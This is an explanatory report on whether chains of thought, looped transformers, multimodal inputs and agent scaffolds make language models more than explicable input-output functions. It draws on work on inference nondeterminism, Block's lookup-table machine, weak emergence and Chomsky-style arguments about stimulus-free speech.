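# Do reasoning loops and recursive architectures make language models more than explicable input-output systems?

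## What is a language model computing when it answers?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do "agents" that write software or browse the web for a user. Researchers disagree about how much this description leaves out. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a philosophical paper under peer review, holds that a model's outputs are "a function of the input", that a model produces nothing without input, and that the same is true of agents. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) attributes everything a model does to a "stimulus-response kind of mechanism", which bigger models only enlarge. Others think the description no longer fits newer designs. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, see a "fundamental shift"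 in models that work through a problem at length before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) accepts that models on their own are passive but attributes "a degree of autonomy" to agents, and *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) presents agents as systems built to "transcend static prompt-response interactions". Both sides are describing the same machinery, which is simple enough to explain in full.

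### One step

A language model's input and output are sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi 2024) describes how training sets them. The model predicts the next token of an existing text, the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token, and backpropagation adjusts the weights based on the difference. After enough text, the predictions become good. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active at a time,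 and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In ordinary use, answering a question does not change the weights.

A forward pass is one run of the network. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) lists its stages for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. First, the model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which lets a position draw on the positions before it, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. The numbers each layer passes to the next are the model's activations. A final operation converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stack has a fixed number of layers, an ordinary pass has a fixed serial depth, which is the number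 of computing steps that must happen one after another before a token appears.

A pass through the network yields a list of probabilities for the next token. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I went to the", which could continue with "market", "beach" or many other words. In a step called sampling, a small routine outside the network picks one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* explains that developers can tune sampling by excluding unlikely tokens or by sharpening or flattening the probabilities. If they sharpen the probabilities all the way, the routine always picks the most likely token, so the choice is no longer random.

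The whole step fits on one line:

next token = F(weights, context, random draw)

The context is everything the model reads at that step. F involves a random draw, but it can still be described as a function. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) counts the random seed, the number that fixes the draws, as an input, so the same weights, context and seed produce the same token. The only difference in Højer's description is that it leaves the draw out and treats the model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns each context a probability distribution over next tokens.

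### The loop

One step gives one token. To get a sentence, the software appends that token to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy and colleagues write this as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model (with its weights and a seed) and ⊕ means "put on the end". The loop continues until the answer is complete. The same M runs every time, and only S grows.

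One consequence is easy to miss. Højer points out that, with sampling switched off, a model that continues "The cat" with "sat" will produce the same text whether the prompt was "The cat" or "The cat sat". F receives a single sequence, with no separate record of who wrote which part. (Chat software does insert marker tokens to show where the user's turn stops, but those are tokens in the context like any others.)

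Suppose a model is given "17 × 6 − 25 =", where each number and symbol is, for simplicity, one token. The model can answer immediately, producing "77" after a single pass if it calculates correctly. It has to do both the multiplication and the subtraction within that pass. If the layers work out 102 along the way, it exists only as a pattern of activations.

Or the model can write the intermediate result down first:

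| Pass | From outside | Written by the model so far | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 6 − 25 = | nothing | 102 |
| 2 | 17 × 6 − 25 = | 102 | − |
| 3 | 17 × 6 − 25 = | 102 − | 25 |
| 4 | 17 × 6 − 25 = | 102 − 25 | = |
| 5 | 17 × 6 − 25 = | 102 − 25 = | 77 |

The model now takes five passes instead of one, and the last pass only has to do a subtraction. The second column stays the same because the model receives no outside input after the question. The fifth context differs from the first only in the text the model wrote, including the second "25", which it copied from the question.

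The random draw can change the answer even when the weights and the question stay the same. Suppose the first pass gives 102 a probability of 95 per cent and 112 a probability of 3 per cent (invented figures). The draw will occasionally select 112. Later passes then take 112 as input, and the final answer will probably be 87. The model may still recover. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often goes back over its earlier text, and that phrases beginning with "wait" or "alternatively" tend to mark where it does so. Later passes take "wait" as input like any other token.

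### What carries over from one step to the next

Levy and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in, and between resets you can read the board and add one word. You could still solve a long problem by writing down what you would need after each reset. The board represents the context, you represent the model, and the ten seconds represent the limited work that one pass can do. On this account, the tokens are the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next, whereas a person with a scratchpad also has memory.

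The model does keep something else, the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the attention layers for all the earlier tokens. Levy and colleagues argue that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens, so the cache saves time but adds no information. That seems right for a standard transformer. A later pass still draws on the layers' intermediate results, which are far richer than the text a reader sees, but the layers would produce the same results again from the same tokens.

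### Where newer designs add computation

Four kinds of system come up whenever someone says that models have moved beyond input and output. They add their computation in different places, as the same sum shows:

| Design | Where the addition is | What happens with 17 × 6 − 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Between the question and the answer, as extra tokens | The model writes "102", perhaps checks it, then answers |
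| Looped model | Inside the forward pass | A block of layers runs several times before "77" appears; any 102 stays in the activations |
| Multimodal model | In the range of inputs and outputs | The sum arrives as a photograph, or the answer leaves as speech |
| Scaffold | In the software around the model | The model writes a request to a calculator, and the software puts "102" into the context |

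A reasoning model runs the loop from the arithmetic on the previous pages for much longer. The text it writes before answering is its chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens for a hard problem. DeepSeek instructed its first version, R1-Zero, to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Training then rewarded correct answers in the right format, and Marjanović and colleagues relay DeepSeek's report that responses grew longer as training went on. Training changed the weights but not the loop, so each token of reasoning still comes from an ordinary pass followed by a draw. Longer responses take more inference-time computation, which is the computation done while answering.

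A looped model spends its extra effort before any token appears. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with methods that lengthen the sequence, and traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The model that Geiping and colleagues built has three parts. A prelude P turns the input x into vectors e, a recurrent block R runs r times, and a coda C turns the final state into probabilities:

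e = P(x)
s₀ = random numbers
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
p = C(sᵣ)

The block reads e again on every turn, so the input keeps influencing the process. The prelude has two layers, the block four and the coda two, for a total of eight. When the block runs 32 times, the signal passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, but the block uses the same weights on every turn. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each turn adds the computation of a full pass through the block, and that a standard key-value cache grows with the number of turns.

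Looping also changes where chance enters. In a chain of thought, the model samples at every written step, so the intermediate 102 is itself sampled. Inside a loop, the model computes each state from the previous one without sampling. Geiping and colleagues start the loop from random numbers, which adds a random draw to F, but they chose this design so that the state would settle in the same place wherever it started.

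This kind of architecture may already be in wide use. *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI built its Astra model with recurrent depth, another name for looping (cited in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

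Multimodal models are an exception, because taking in images changes what the context can contain but does not in itself add reasoning steps. In the agents that Sumers and colleagues surveyed in 2023, a separate model usually described the image in words and the language model read the description. Many newer systems convert the image directly into vectors and place them in the context alongside those for text. The same loop can also output sound or commands for a robot. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of agents, groups multimodal input with physical embodiment and tool use as ways for a model to react to its surroundings.

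A scaffold is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly. In the scheme Sumers and colleagues describe, the software fills in a prompt from stored variables, calls the model, interprets its output as an action, carries out the action, and stores the result for the next call. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs this kind of loop. Starting from a user's request, it gathers context, acts, and checks the results.

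The "102" in the table came from outside the model, since a calculator produced it rather than a forward pass. If we treat the model and calculator as one system, however, that system received only the question and computed the rest. Disputes about whether behaviour "goes beyond the input" can depend on this choice of boundary without anyone noticing. In this report, "current input" means what reaches the whole system from outside during an episode. The calculator's answer is therefore part of the context but not of the current input, while the content of a web page that an agent fetches counts as current input because it comes from outside the system.

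Real products mix these designs freely. A reasoning model can read images, run inside a scaffold and have a looped block in the middle.

### What is lost when an episode ends

Tokens are the only carrier of state in standard transformers, but not in some other designs. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) mentions block-recurrent transformers, which carry an internal state from one stretch of text to the next. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) defines Coconut, a method in which the model produces vectors where a reasoning model would write words. The vectors don't appear in the output. But under this definition, each one is a deterministic function of the input, the tokens already produced and the earlier vectors, so anyone with the weights, the input and the output tokens could in principle recompute them all.

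Most of what happens during an episode does not last. A standard model discards its activations after each pass, except for what the cache holds, and the software eventually clears the cache too. The context lasts longer, but it has a maximum length. In Højer's definition, the next token depends on at most the last L tokens, so anything earlier has no effect unless something in the window repeats it. The context is also lost when the session closes, unless someone has saved it. Answering a question leaves the weights unchanged, so if someone asks for 17 × 6 − 25 again tomorrow in a new session, the model starts from the same place and has no record of having worked out 102.

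Sumers and colleagues call language models "stateless" because they keep nothing between calls. Scaffolds exist partly to work around this. Sumers and colleagues describe how software can maintain a working memory for the current task, an episodic memory of past events and a semantic memory of facts. The model receives what the software retrieves as text in a new context and processes it in the same way as anything a user types. Another option is to keep training the model on what it has done, which Sumers and colleagues class as a costly form of learning. This changes the weights, so the next episode begins with a different F.

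## What could it mean to exceed the input and the built-in capabilities?

Further training would change F itself, but within a single episode an answer has only three obvious sources: the weights, whatever arrives from outside, and the random draws. Whether the answer can go beyond them depends on what "beyond" means, and people who disagree about this often mean different things. It helps to separate five meanings, because a system can go beyond its input in one sense but not another.

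| Reading | Exact statement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | Something besides the weights, the current input and chance makes a difference to the output | Hold all three fixed, run the system again, and look for a different output |
| Computation | One forward pass of the network could not have produced the output | Compare answers after one pass with answers after many, and prove limits on what a single pass can do |
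| Ability | The system solves problems that the model it was trained from could not | Give both the same problems, and let the older model try many times |
| Explanation | No account shorter than running the system predicts its output | Look for a shorter account and measure how much of the output it predicts |
| Initiation | The system acts without an identifiable trigger | Trace each action back through the context and the software to whatever set it off |

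A model's built-in capabilities are whatever its weights and architecture enable it to do, so by definition it cannot exceed them. Whether a model has gained abilities is therefore only an interesting question when we compare it with its version before the new training. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, because an ability that the earlier version showed only once in a thousand tries was already there.

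The computation reading has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a model's particular weights need more than one pass to solve a problem, as when the model gets 17 × 6 − 25 wrong in one pass but right after writing down 102. The strong form is that no choice of weights would let a network of that depth solve the problem in one pass. Establishing this takes a mathematical proof. On the initiation reading, a clock tick counts as a trigger, so a program that starts at midnight because someone scheduled it does not qualify as initiating its own activity.

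These readings are easy to confuse. Players can't predict the output of a random number generator in a computer game, yet its seed fixes every number it will produce. Similarly, the model that needed five passes for the sum did more than one pass could do, but the weights, the question and the draws still fixed each token.

### Why no loop escapes determination

Of the five, determination is the one that simple logic can settle. Take the loop in Levy and colleagues' notation, where S₀ is the user's input, and write w for the weights and r₁, r₂ and so on for the random draws. The first two turns are

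S₁ = S₀ ⊕ F(w, S₀, r₁)
S₂ = S₁ ⊕ F(w, S₁, r₂)

S₂ seems to depend on something new, namely S₁, which contains a token the user never typed. But the first line defines S₁ in terms of w, S₀ and r₁. Put that definition into the second line and S₁ drops out, leaving S₂ as a function of w, S₀, r₁ and r₂. The same substitution works at every later step, so after n steps

Sₙ = Gₙ(w, S₀, r₁, …, rₙ)

for some function Gₙ. A composition of functions is a function. The length of the answer is no exception, because the model stops by producing an end marker, which is a token like any other, or because the software cuts it off at a preset limit.

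In the worked sum, the input to the fifth pass includes "102", which was not in the question. The five passes together show that it came from the weights, the question and a random draw. Someone who looks only at the fifth pass will see a model working from material nobody gave it.

Newer designs do not change this. A looped model's final state is a function of the input and the random starting numbers. A calculator that a model uses as a tool is also a function. The web pages an agent fetches are part of its current input, even though the agent may have influenced which pages it received, and two runs that differ in an early random draw may end up reading quite different pages. If a system updates its weights as it works, its weights at each moment are still a function of its starting weights and what has happened since.

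*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* is right that a model's outputs are a function of the input, provided the weights and the random draws count as inputs too. But this rules out little. If a person's next brain state depends only on the last one, incoming signals and chance, then whatever that person says is also a function of those things, though Descartes and Chomsky each had reasons to doubt that condition. The composition argument applies to anything that proceeds step by step according to a rule, so it is a poor way to tell a trivial system from a sophisticated one.

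### What chance adds

Because of sampling, the same model may answer the same question with 77 today and 87 tomorrow. In a narrow sense, its input and built-in capabilities did not determine the answer. But the difference comes from chance, as with the roll of a die, and the random draw includes no check on whether the chosen token is a good one.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a less obvious problem with treating the random draw as one more input. There are many ways to rewrite a system with random outputs as a deterministic function plus noise variables. Suppose the draw is a number between 0 and 1, and the model gives 102 a probability of 95 per cent. One sampling routine could choose 102 whenever the number is below 0.95, and another whenever it is above 0.05. Over many runs, nobody could tell these routines apart, but on a draw of 0.02 the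 first picks 102 and the second does not. An observer therefore can't work out from the model's overall behaviour what it would have answered to a different prompt with the same draw. That requires details of how the sampling works. This limits what observers can infer, but the model, prompt, sampling routine and draw together still determine the output.

Developers switch the randomness off by setting a parameter called the temperature to zero, which should make the output the same every time but often doesn't. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. Accuracy on the same task varied by up to 15 per cent between runs. When GPT-4o answered college mathematics questions with a few worked examples in the prompt, it chose the same option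 in all ten runs for only half of them, and it didn't write the same text in all ten runs for any of them. Another model, Mixtral, got 75 per cent of those questions right in at least one run but only 3 per cent right in every run.

Atil and colleagues held the weights, the input and the seed fixed, and the output still changed. By itself, this looks like a positive result on the determination test. But when they ran one of the smaller models on their own machines, without the optimisations that commercial services use for speed, its output became fully repeatable, so those optimisations may have caused the variation.

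The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1. A forward pass contains a huge number of additions, and the rounding differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91, while another gave "have" 46.65 and "know" 46.64. The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", so their contexts differed from then on.

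In a long chain of thought, rounding differences have more chances to change the output. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests processed together), with the models always choosing the most probable token. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations when it calculated in a common 16-bit format. The standard deviation for an ordinary model of the same size was under 2 points. With 32-bit numbers, which round much less coarsely, the variation on that test disappeared for all four models.

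Yuan and colleagues say the order of additions can change on a single, unchanged machine because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines quotes and disputes this explanation, noting that a processor returns identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times. It attributes the change to batch size instead. A server groups requests from many users and divides up the additions according to the size of the group, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is.

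Thinking Machines tested this by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. That is strong evidence for the batching account, at least for this setup. The two explanations also overlap, since batch size was one of the things that Yuan and colleagues varied. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the rewritten routines.

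How much this variation in output matters depends on the task. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that outputs at temperature zero differed in wording about 1 to 7 per cent of the time, but that a second model judged the answers equivalent in more than 99 per cent of cases.

On the determination reading, the formula therefore needs one more term, for the state of the machine. A user can receive an answer that the weights, the prompt and the seed did not fix, because the output also depended on how many other people were using the server. Nobody who says that reasoning models exceed their input means this, and when the machine's state is also held fixed, the test comes out negative.

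### Two machines with the same outputs

*An Essay concerning machine understanding* goes further than calling a model a function and describes it as a stimulus-response mechanism. That is a claim about what happens inside the model, and it does not follow from the model being a function. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, and the many ways to compute one may have almost nothing in common.

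The classic illustration is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagines in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It is built to pass a one-hour Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a human. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is finite, so programmers list every one in which the second party replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge might say, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produced it, a view he calls psychologism.

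A language model can't be a table of this kind, because the table would need far more entries than the model has weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and contexts of exactly ten tokens, the length of a short sentence, there are 50,000¹⁰ possible contexts, or about 10⁴⁷, and each needs its own entry. DeepSeek-V3 has fewer than 10¹² weights, so the table would have around 10³⁵ entries for every weight. At 18 tokens, the table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, puts at about 10⁸⁰.

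Most of those contexts are gibberish, but the table is still far too large without them. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, supposes that only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which still gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) takes the real objection to be that the table "works" but needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates how long a test such a machine could pass given the laws of physics, and its author's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds.

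Block anticipated the objection about size. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, even if nobody could build it. That reply seems right, but because his machine is impossible to build, it can't serve as a hypothesis about how an actual model works.

Others dispute that the machine itself lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table need not be written by a team of people. A compiler could in principle take an intelligent program and automatically transform it, step by step, into a table of all its responses. On this view the table is an "optimized" version of the original program, and anyone who grants mental states to the original should grant them to the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*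 accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes, which would undo Block's conclusion. McDermott's point is hard to dismiss, though his table retrieves answers worked out earlier, whereas a language model has to do at least some of the work after the question arrives.

Choi makes this contrast measurable. A system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of different answers it can give, and it "knows" a subject if a description of fixed size covers an unlimited number. The rules of long multiplication fit on a page and work for numbers of any length, while a multiplication table needs a new entry for each new pair. Oddly, this means that a chip that adds 64-bit numbers does not know addition, because adding longer numbers would take a bigger chip. Choi endorses this as a prediction of the definition.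 "Knows" is a technical term here, but the distinction is useful, and by this measure language models count as using compact rules for most of what people ask them.

A compact rule can still be shallow. Block also discusses Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 psychiatrist program, which used about 200 lines of code to look for words such as "father" and reply with stock phrases. The program did not rely on a lookup table of conversations, but Block calls it totally without intelligence. Counting the entries a lookup table would need shows that a model must generalise, but not how well it does so. Block also thinks that a machine with real mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, rather than merely echoing its makers. His argument therefore counts against inferring that little happens inside a system because it is a function, and against inferring that its processing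 is intelligent because its answers are sensible.

### Unrolling a loop

A related argument applies to looped networks. A network with a feedback connection, run for ten steps, gives the same answers as ten copies of the network chained so that each copy's output feeds into the next. Signals in the chain travel in one direction only. In the same way, an ordinary stack of 132 layers, with the block's weights repeated, could replace the looped model that Geiping and colleagues built.

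Doerig and colleagues used this equivalence in 2019 to argue against theories that tie consciousness to feedback, mainly integrated information theory. That theory assigns a system a quantity, Φ, based on how its parts act on one another, and gives purely one-way networks a Φ of zero. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) restates this "unfolding argument" as the claim that a one-way network with zero Φ can perfectly emulate the behaviour of any conscious system with feedback. No behavioural experiment could then tell the two apart, so nobody can test the theory directly.

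Defenders of the theory accept the equivalence. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) replies that "being is not doing", meaning that two systems can do the same things and differ in what they are. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports that other critics have challenged the argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds. Recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback in the brain, also has a way around the argument. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes a version of that theory about the algorithm from one about physical causes. The unrolled network shares the algorithm but not the physical causes, because its later parts never act back on its earlier ones.

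However the dispute over consciousness is resolved, a system with feedback can still be an input-output function, and two such systems can have very different internal organisation. The equivalence between feedback networks and one-way networks also has limits. *Consciousness* (2014) notes that it holds for computations with a maximum number of steps, and that the one-way network will generally need many more nodes. A loop that runs until it has finished, however long that takes, has no single unrolled equivalent for all inputs. The computation reading concerns one pass through the network somebody actually built, so a far deeper network that could do the same job in one pass would not refute it.

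### Surprising, and still explicable

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines "take me by surprise with great frequency", a remark that Choi quotes. He said this was largely because he had not done the calculations himself. He thought Lovelace's objection rested on the false assumption that someone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

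Turing's reply counts against the idea that the makers of a machine must already know what it will do. It gives less support to the claim that the machine is inexplicable, because surprise depends on the observer. The product of two 40-digit numbers will surprise almost everybody, even though long multiplication explains every digit of it.

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a less subjective notion, weak emergence. A property of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's parts, their rules and outside conditions, but only by simulation. A standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. One starting pattern of five living cells takes 1,103 steps to settle into stable and repeating shapes. The rules are short and involve no chance, but people found that number by running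 the game. Once they have run it, they can trace the state of any cell back to the start. So a weakly emergent property can be fully determined and have a complete step-by-step account of how it arose.

Computational irreducibility rules out a shortcut to running the system, but a shorter account could mean one with fewer steps or one with fewer words. The Game of Life has a tiny description and a long run. A language model is closer to the reverse, since one forward pass takes a fraction of a second but the model's description contains billions of numbers. For such a model, the useful explanation is often a brief rule that predicts much of what the weights do.

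Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, give this a mathematical form. They treat an explanation as a simpler predictor B, which takes the same input as the model M and predicts some feature of the output, such as whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. A good B makes the following sum small:

length of B + α × (uncertainty about M's output that remains once B's prediction is known)

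The number α sets how much accuracy matters relative to brevity. If M involves no randomness, a copy of M predicts its output perfectly, but Holtzman and colleagues call this a "degenerate" explanation because it doesn't help anyone understand the model. Their formula makes explanation a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no answer.

The running examples show how the degrees work. The six-word explanation "The model does the sum correctly" is enough to predict the answer 77 without looking at the weights. If a draw has put 112 in place of 102, that one extra fact is enough to predict 87 by subtraction. With the Feynman prompt, anyone could have predicted that the model would place his birth in New York, but to predict whether it would write "Queens, New York" or "New York City", they would have had to run the model and know how busy the server was. The exact wording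 may well be weakly emergent even when the content is easy to predict.

The explanation reading is also easier to refute than to prove. An accurate predictor that needs little compute would refute it for the kind of output predicted. A failed search for such a predictor proves little, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given result.

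## Do language models only ever respond to a stimulus?

If human speech also follows from brain states, incoming signals and chance, being a function does not distinguish a language model from a person. Someone who thinks models merely respond, while people do something more, needs another argument. The best available one is about ordinary conversation, and Descartes gave the first version in 1637.

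### Descartes' language test

Descartes accepted most of the "mechanical philosophy" of his time, which explained nature by parts that push on one another. Animals and human bodies were machines on this view, so he asked how anyone could tell a real person from a machine built to look like one. One of his two tests was language. He could easily imagine a machine that produces words when something acts on it, such as one that cries out when touched in a certain place. But he denied that a machine could vary its words to give a fitting reply to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can.

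In 1668, Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, set a stricter test. Carchidi reports that Cordemoy would credit another body with a mind if its signs fitted his own, gave him new ideas, and had "no respect at all to the state they are in". A cry of pain fails the last condition because it depends on the state of whoever cries out.

A current chatbot comes close to passing Descartes' test as he worded it, since it can reply appropriately to almost anything. Tobias Rees suggested in 2022 that models such as GPT-3 might have crossed Descartes' threshold. The modern argument therefore relies on Cordemoy's condition that speech must be independent of the speaker's circumstances.

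### Chomsky against Skinner

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner treated speech as a set of responses controlled by stimuli around the speaker. On this view, a person facing a red chair says "red" because of one property of the chair and "chair" because of another.

In a 1959 review, Noam Chomsky attacked B. F. Skinner's view that speech is a response to stimuli. Suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would attribute the remark to subtle properties of the painting. But the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or asked whether you remembered last summer's camping trip. Skinner could find a matching property for any of these remarks, but only after hearing it. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response", Chomsky wrote, and if we can identify a cause only after seeing its effect, the theory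 predicts nothing. He added that stimuli of this kind are no longer part of the outside world, as with the camping trip, which is in the speaker's memory rather than in the room.

Skinner had missed what Chomsky later called the "creative aspect of language use". It has three properties, which must all be present at once. The table gives Carchidi's account of each, with his verdict on language models.

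| Property | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-free | Surroundings may elicit a remark but do not cause it, and no fixed list pairs remarks with situations or bodily states | Stimulus-controlled |
| Unbounded | A person can express an unlimited range of new thoughts | Weakly unbounded: the models combine words in unlimited new ways, but it is unclear that they express thoughts |
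| Appropriate | Others recognise the remark as fitting and have thoughts that correspond to the speaker's | Functionally appropriate: the output fits because people shaped the model to serve a purpose |

"Creative" has an unusual meaning here, under which asking a friend whether to eat outside can count as creative even though proving a theorem may not. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* uses the word in the ordinary way, for results that are new, surprising and valuable. It concludes that agents already produce some of these results but do not yet overturn the assumptions of a field. Because Carchidi's paper uses the word differently, both papers could be right.

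Creativity in Chomsky's sense requires productivity, the ability to build new structures from fixed elements by following rules, but the speaker must also use that ability freely and appropriately. In the 1930s Alan Turing and other mathematicians showed how a finite machine can generate an unlimited set of results, which gave linguists a way to study how a finite brain can produce an unlimited number of sentences. This does not explain why a speaker chooses one of those sentences at a particular moment, and Chomsky suspects that science may never explain it. The choice does not look determined, but it does not look random either, because other people find it appropriate.

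### Carchidi's argument

Carchidi applied all this to language models in 2024 and extended it to agents in *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*. Put together, the two papers make four claims:

1. A language model produces output only when it receives input, and then it always produces some.
2. An observer can name the trigger beforehand, without knowing what the prompt is about. Nobody can do this for human speech.
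3. When models give better answers, their productivity has improved. Their outputs stand in the same relation to their inputs as before.
4. The answers suit the situation only in the way that a working tool suits its job.

He concludes, in Chomsky's terms, that something can impel a model to act but the model is never inclined to.

The 2024 article covers transformers and the chatbots that developers make from them with human feedback. The journal accepted it on 10 September 2024, two days before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the article does not discuss long chains of thought, looped networks, images or agents. Carchidi thinks the mechanisms behind stimulus-freedom and unboundedness are computable in principle, so a system with purpose-built modules might reproduce them, though he is less hopeful about appropriateness. The later paper discusses agents and cites a catalogue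 of 18 design patterns. As he reads them, the agent serves identifiable human goals in every pattern. The paper does not consider whether looping or a long chain of thought changes anything.

### Needing an input

A bare model does nothing until some software calls it, but the call need not supply the content of what the model writes. Developers can run a model on an otherwise empty context, containing only the marker that opens every text. Depending on the random draws, it may write a recipe, a news report or a piece of code. The marker contains no information about cooking, so the content of the recipe comes from the model's weights and the draws.

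A rough calculation shows how little a short prompt may determine. With a vocabulary of 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, each token of a prompt can carry at most 16 bits of information. "Write me a story" is about four tokens, so it carries at most 64 bits. If sampling leaves an average of one bit of choice per token, equivalent to a coin toss (an invented figure), a story of 1,000 tokens is one of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ that the model could have written for the same prompt. The model writes a story because of the prompt, but the random draws determine which story it writes, and the weights explain why the story makes sense.

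Some prompts almost completely determine the output. Given "17 × 6 − 25 =", a competent model will answer 77 regardless of the randomness in sampling, whereas a request for a story leaves much more to chance. The share of an output that its input explains therefore varies enormously, and the statement that models only respond to input does not capture this difference.

The claim also needs a comparison with a person who receives no input, and nobody has ever observed one. Even in a dark, silent room, a person still gets signals from the lungs, gut and joints, and still has a lifetime of memories. Carchidi accepts in his own definition that stimuli elicit human speech. If so, needing a prompt does not distinguish models from people. He has to show that prompts cause a model's words in a way that situations do not cause ours.

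People can ignore a question, while a chatbot always replies. (A model can return an empty answer by producing its end marker immediately, but Carchidi counts any such exception as more programming.) This difference in how today's products behave is real, but it doesn't seem deep, because a company could easily train a chatbot to stay silent half the time and nobody would think that made it free.

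### Naming the trigger in advance

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* argues that Skinner's problem does not arise for language models, because an observer can predict that a prompt will produce an output without knowing the topic or the user's mood. This is correct, but the prediction is only that there will be an output, and Chomsky's complaint against Skinner was about which words the speaker would choose.

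A multimodal model given a photograph of the painting and asked for a remark might write "Dutch" or suggest moving the frame up a little. An onlooker who sees only the surroundings and hears only the words can't tell which feature of the photograph will matter until the model answers. In this respect, the model is as unpredictable to the onlooker as the person was.

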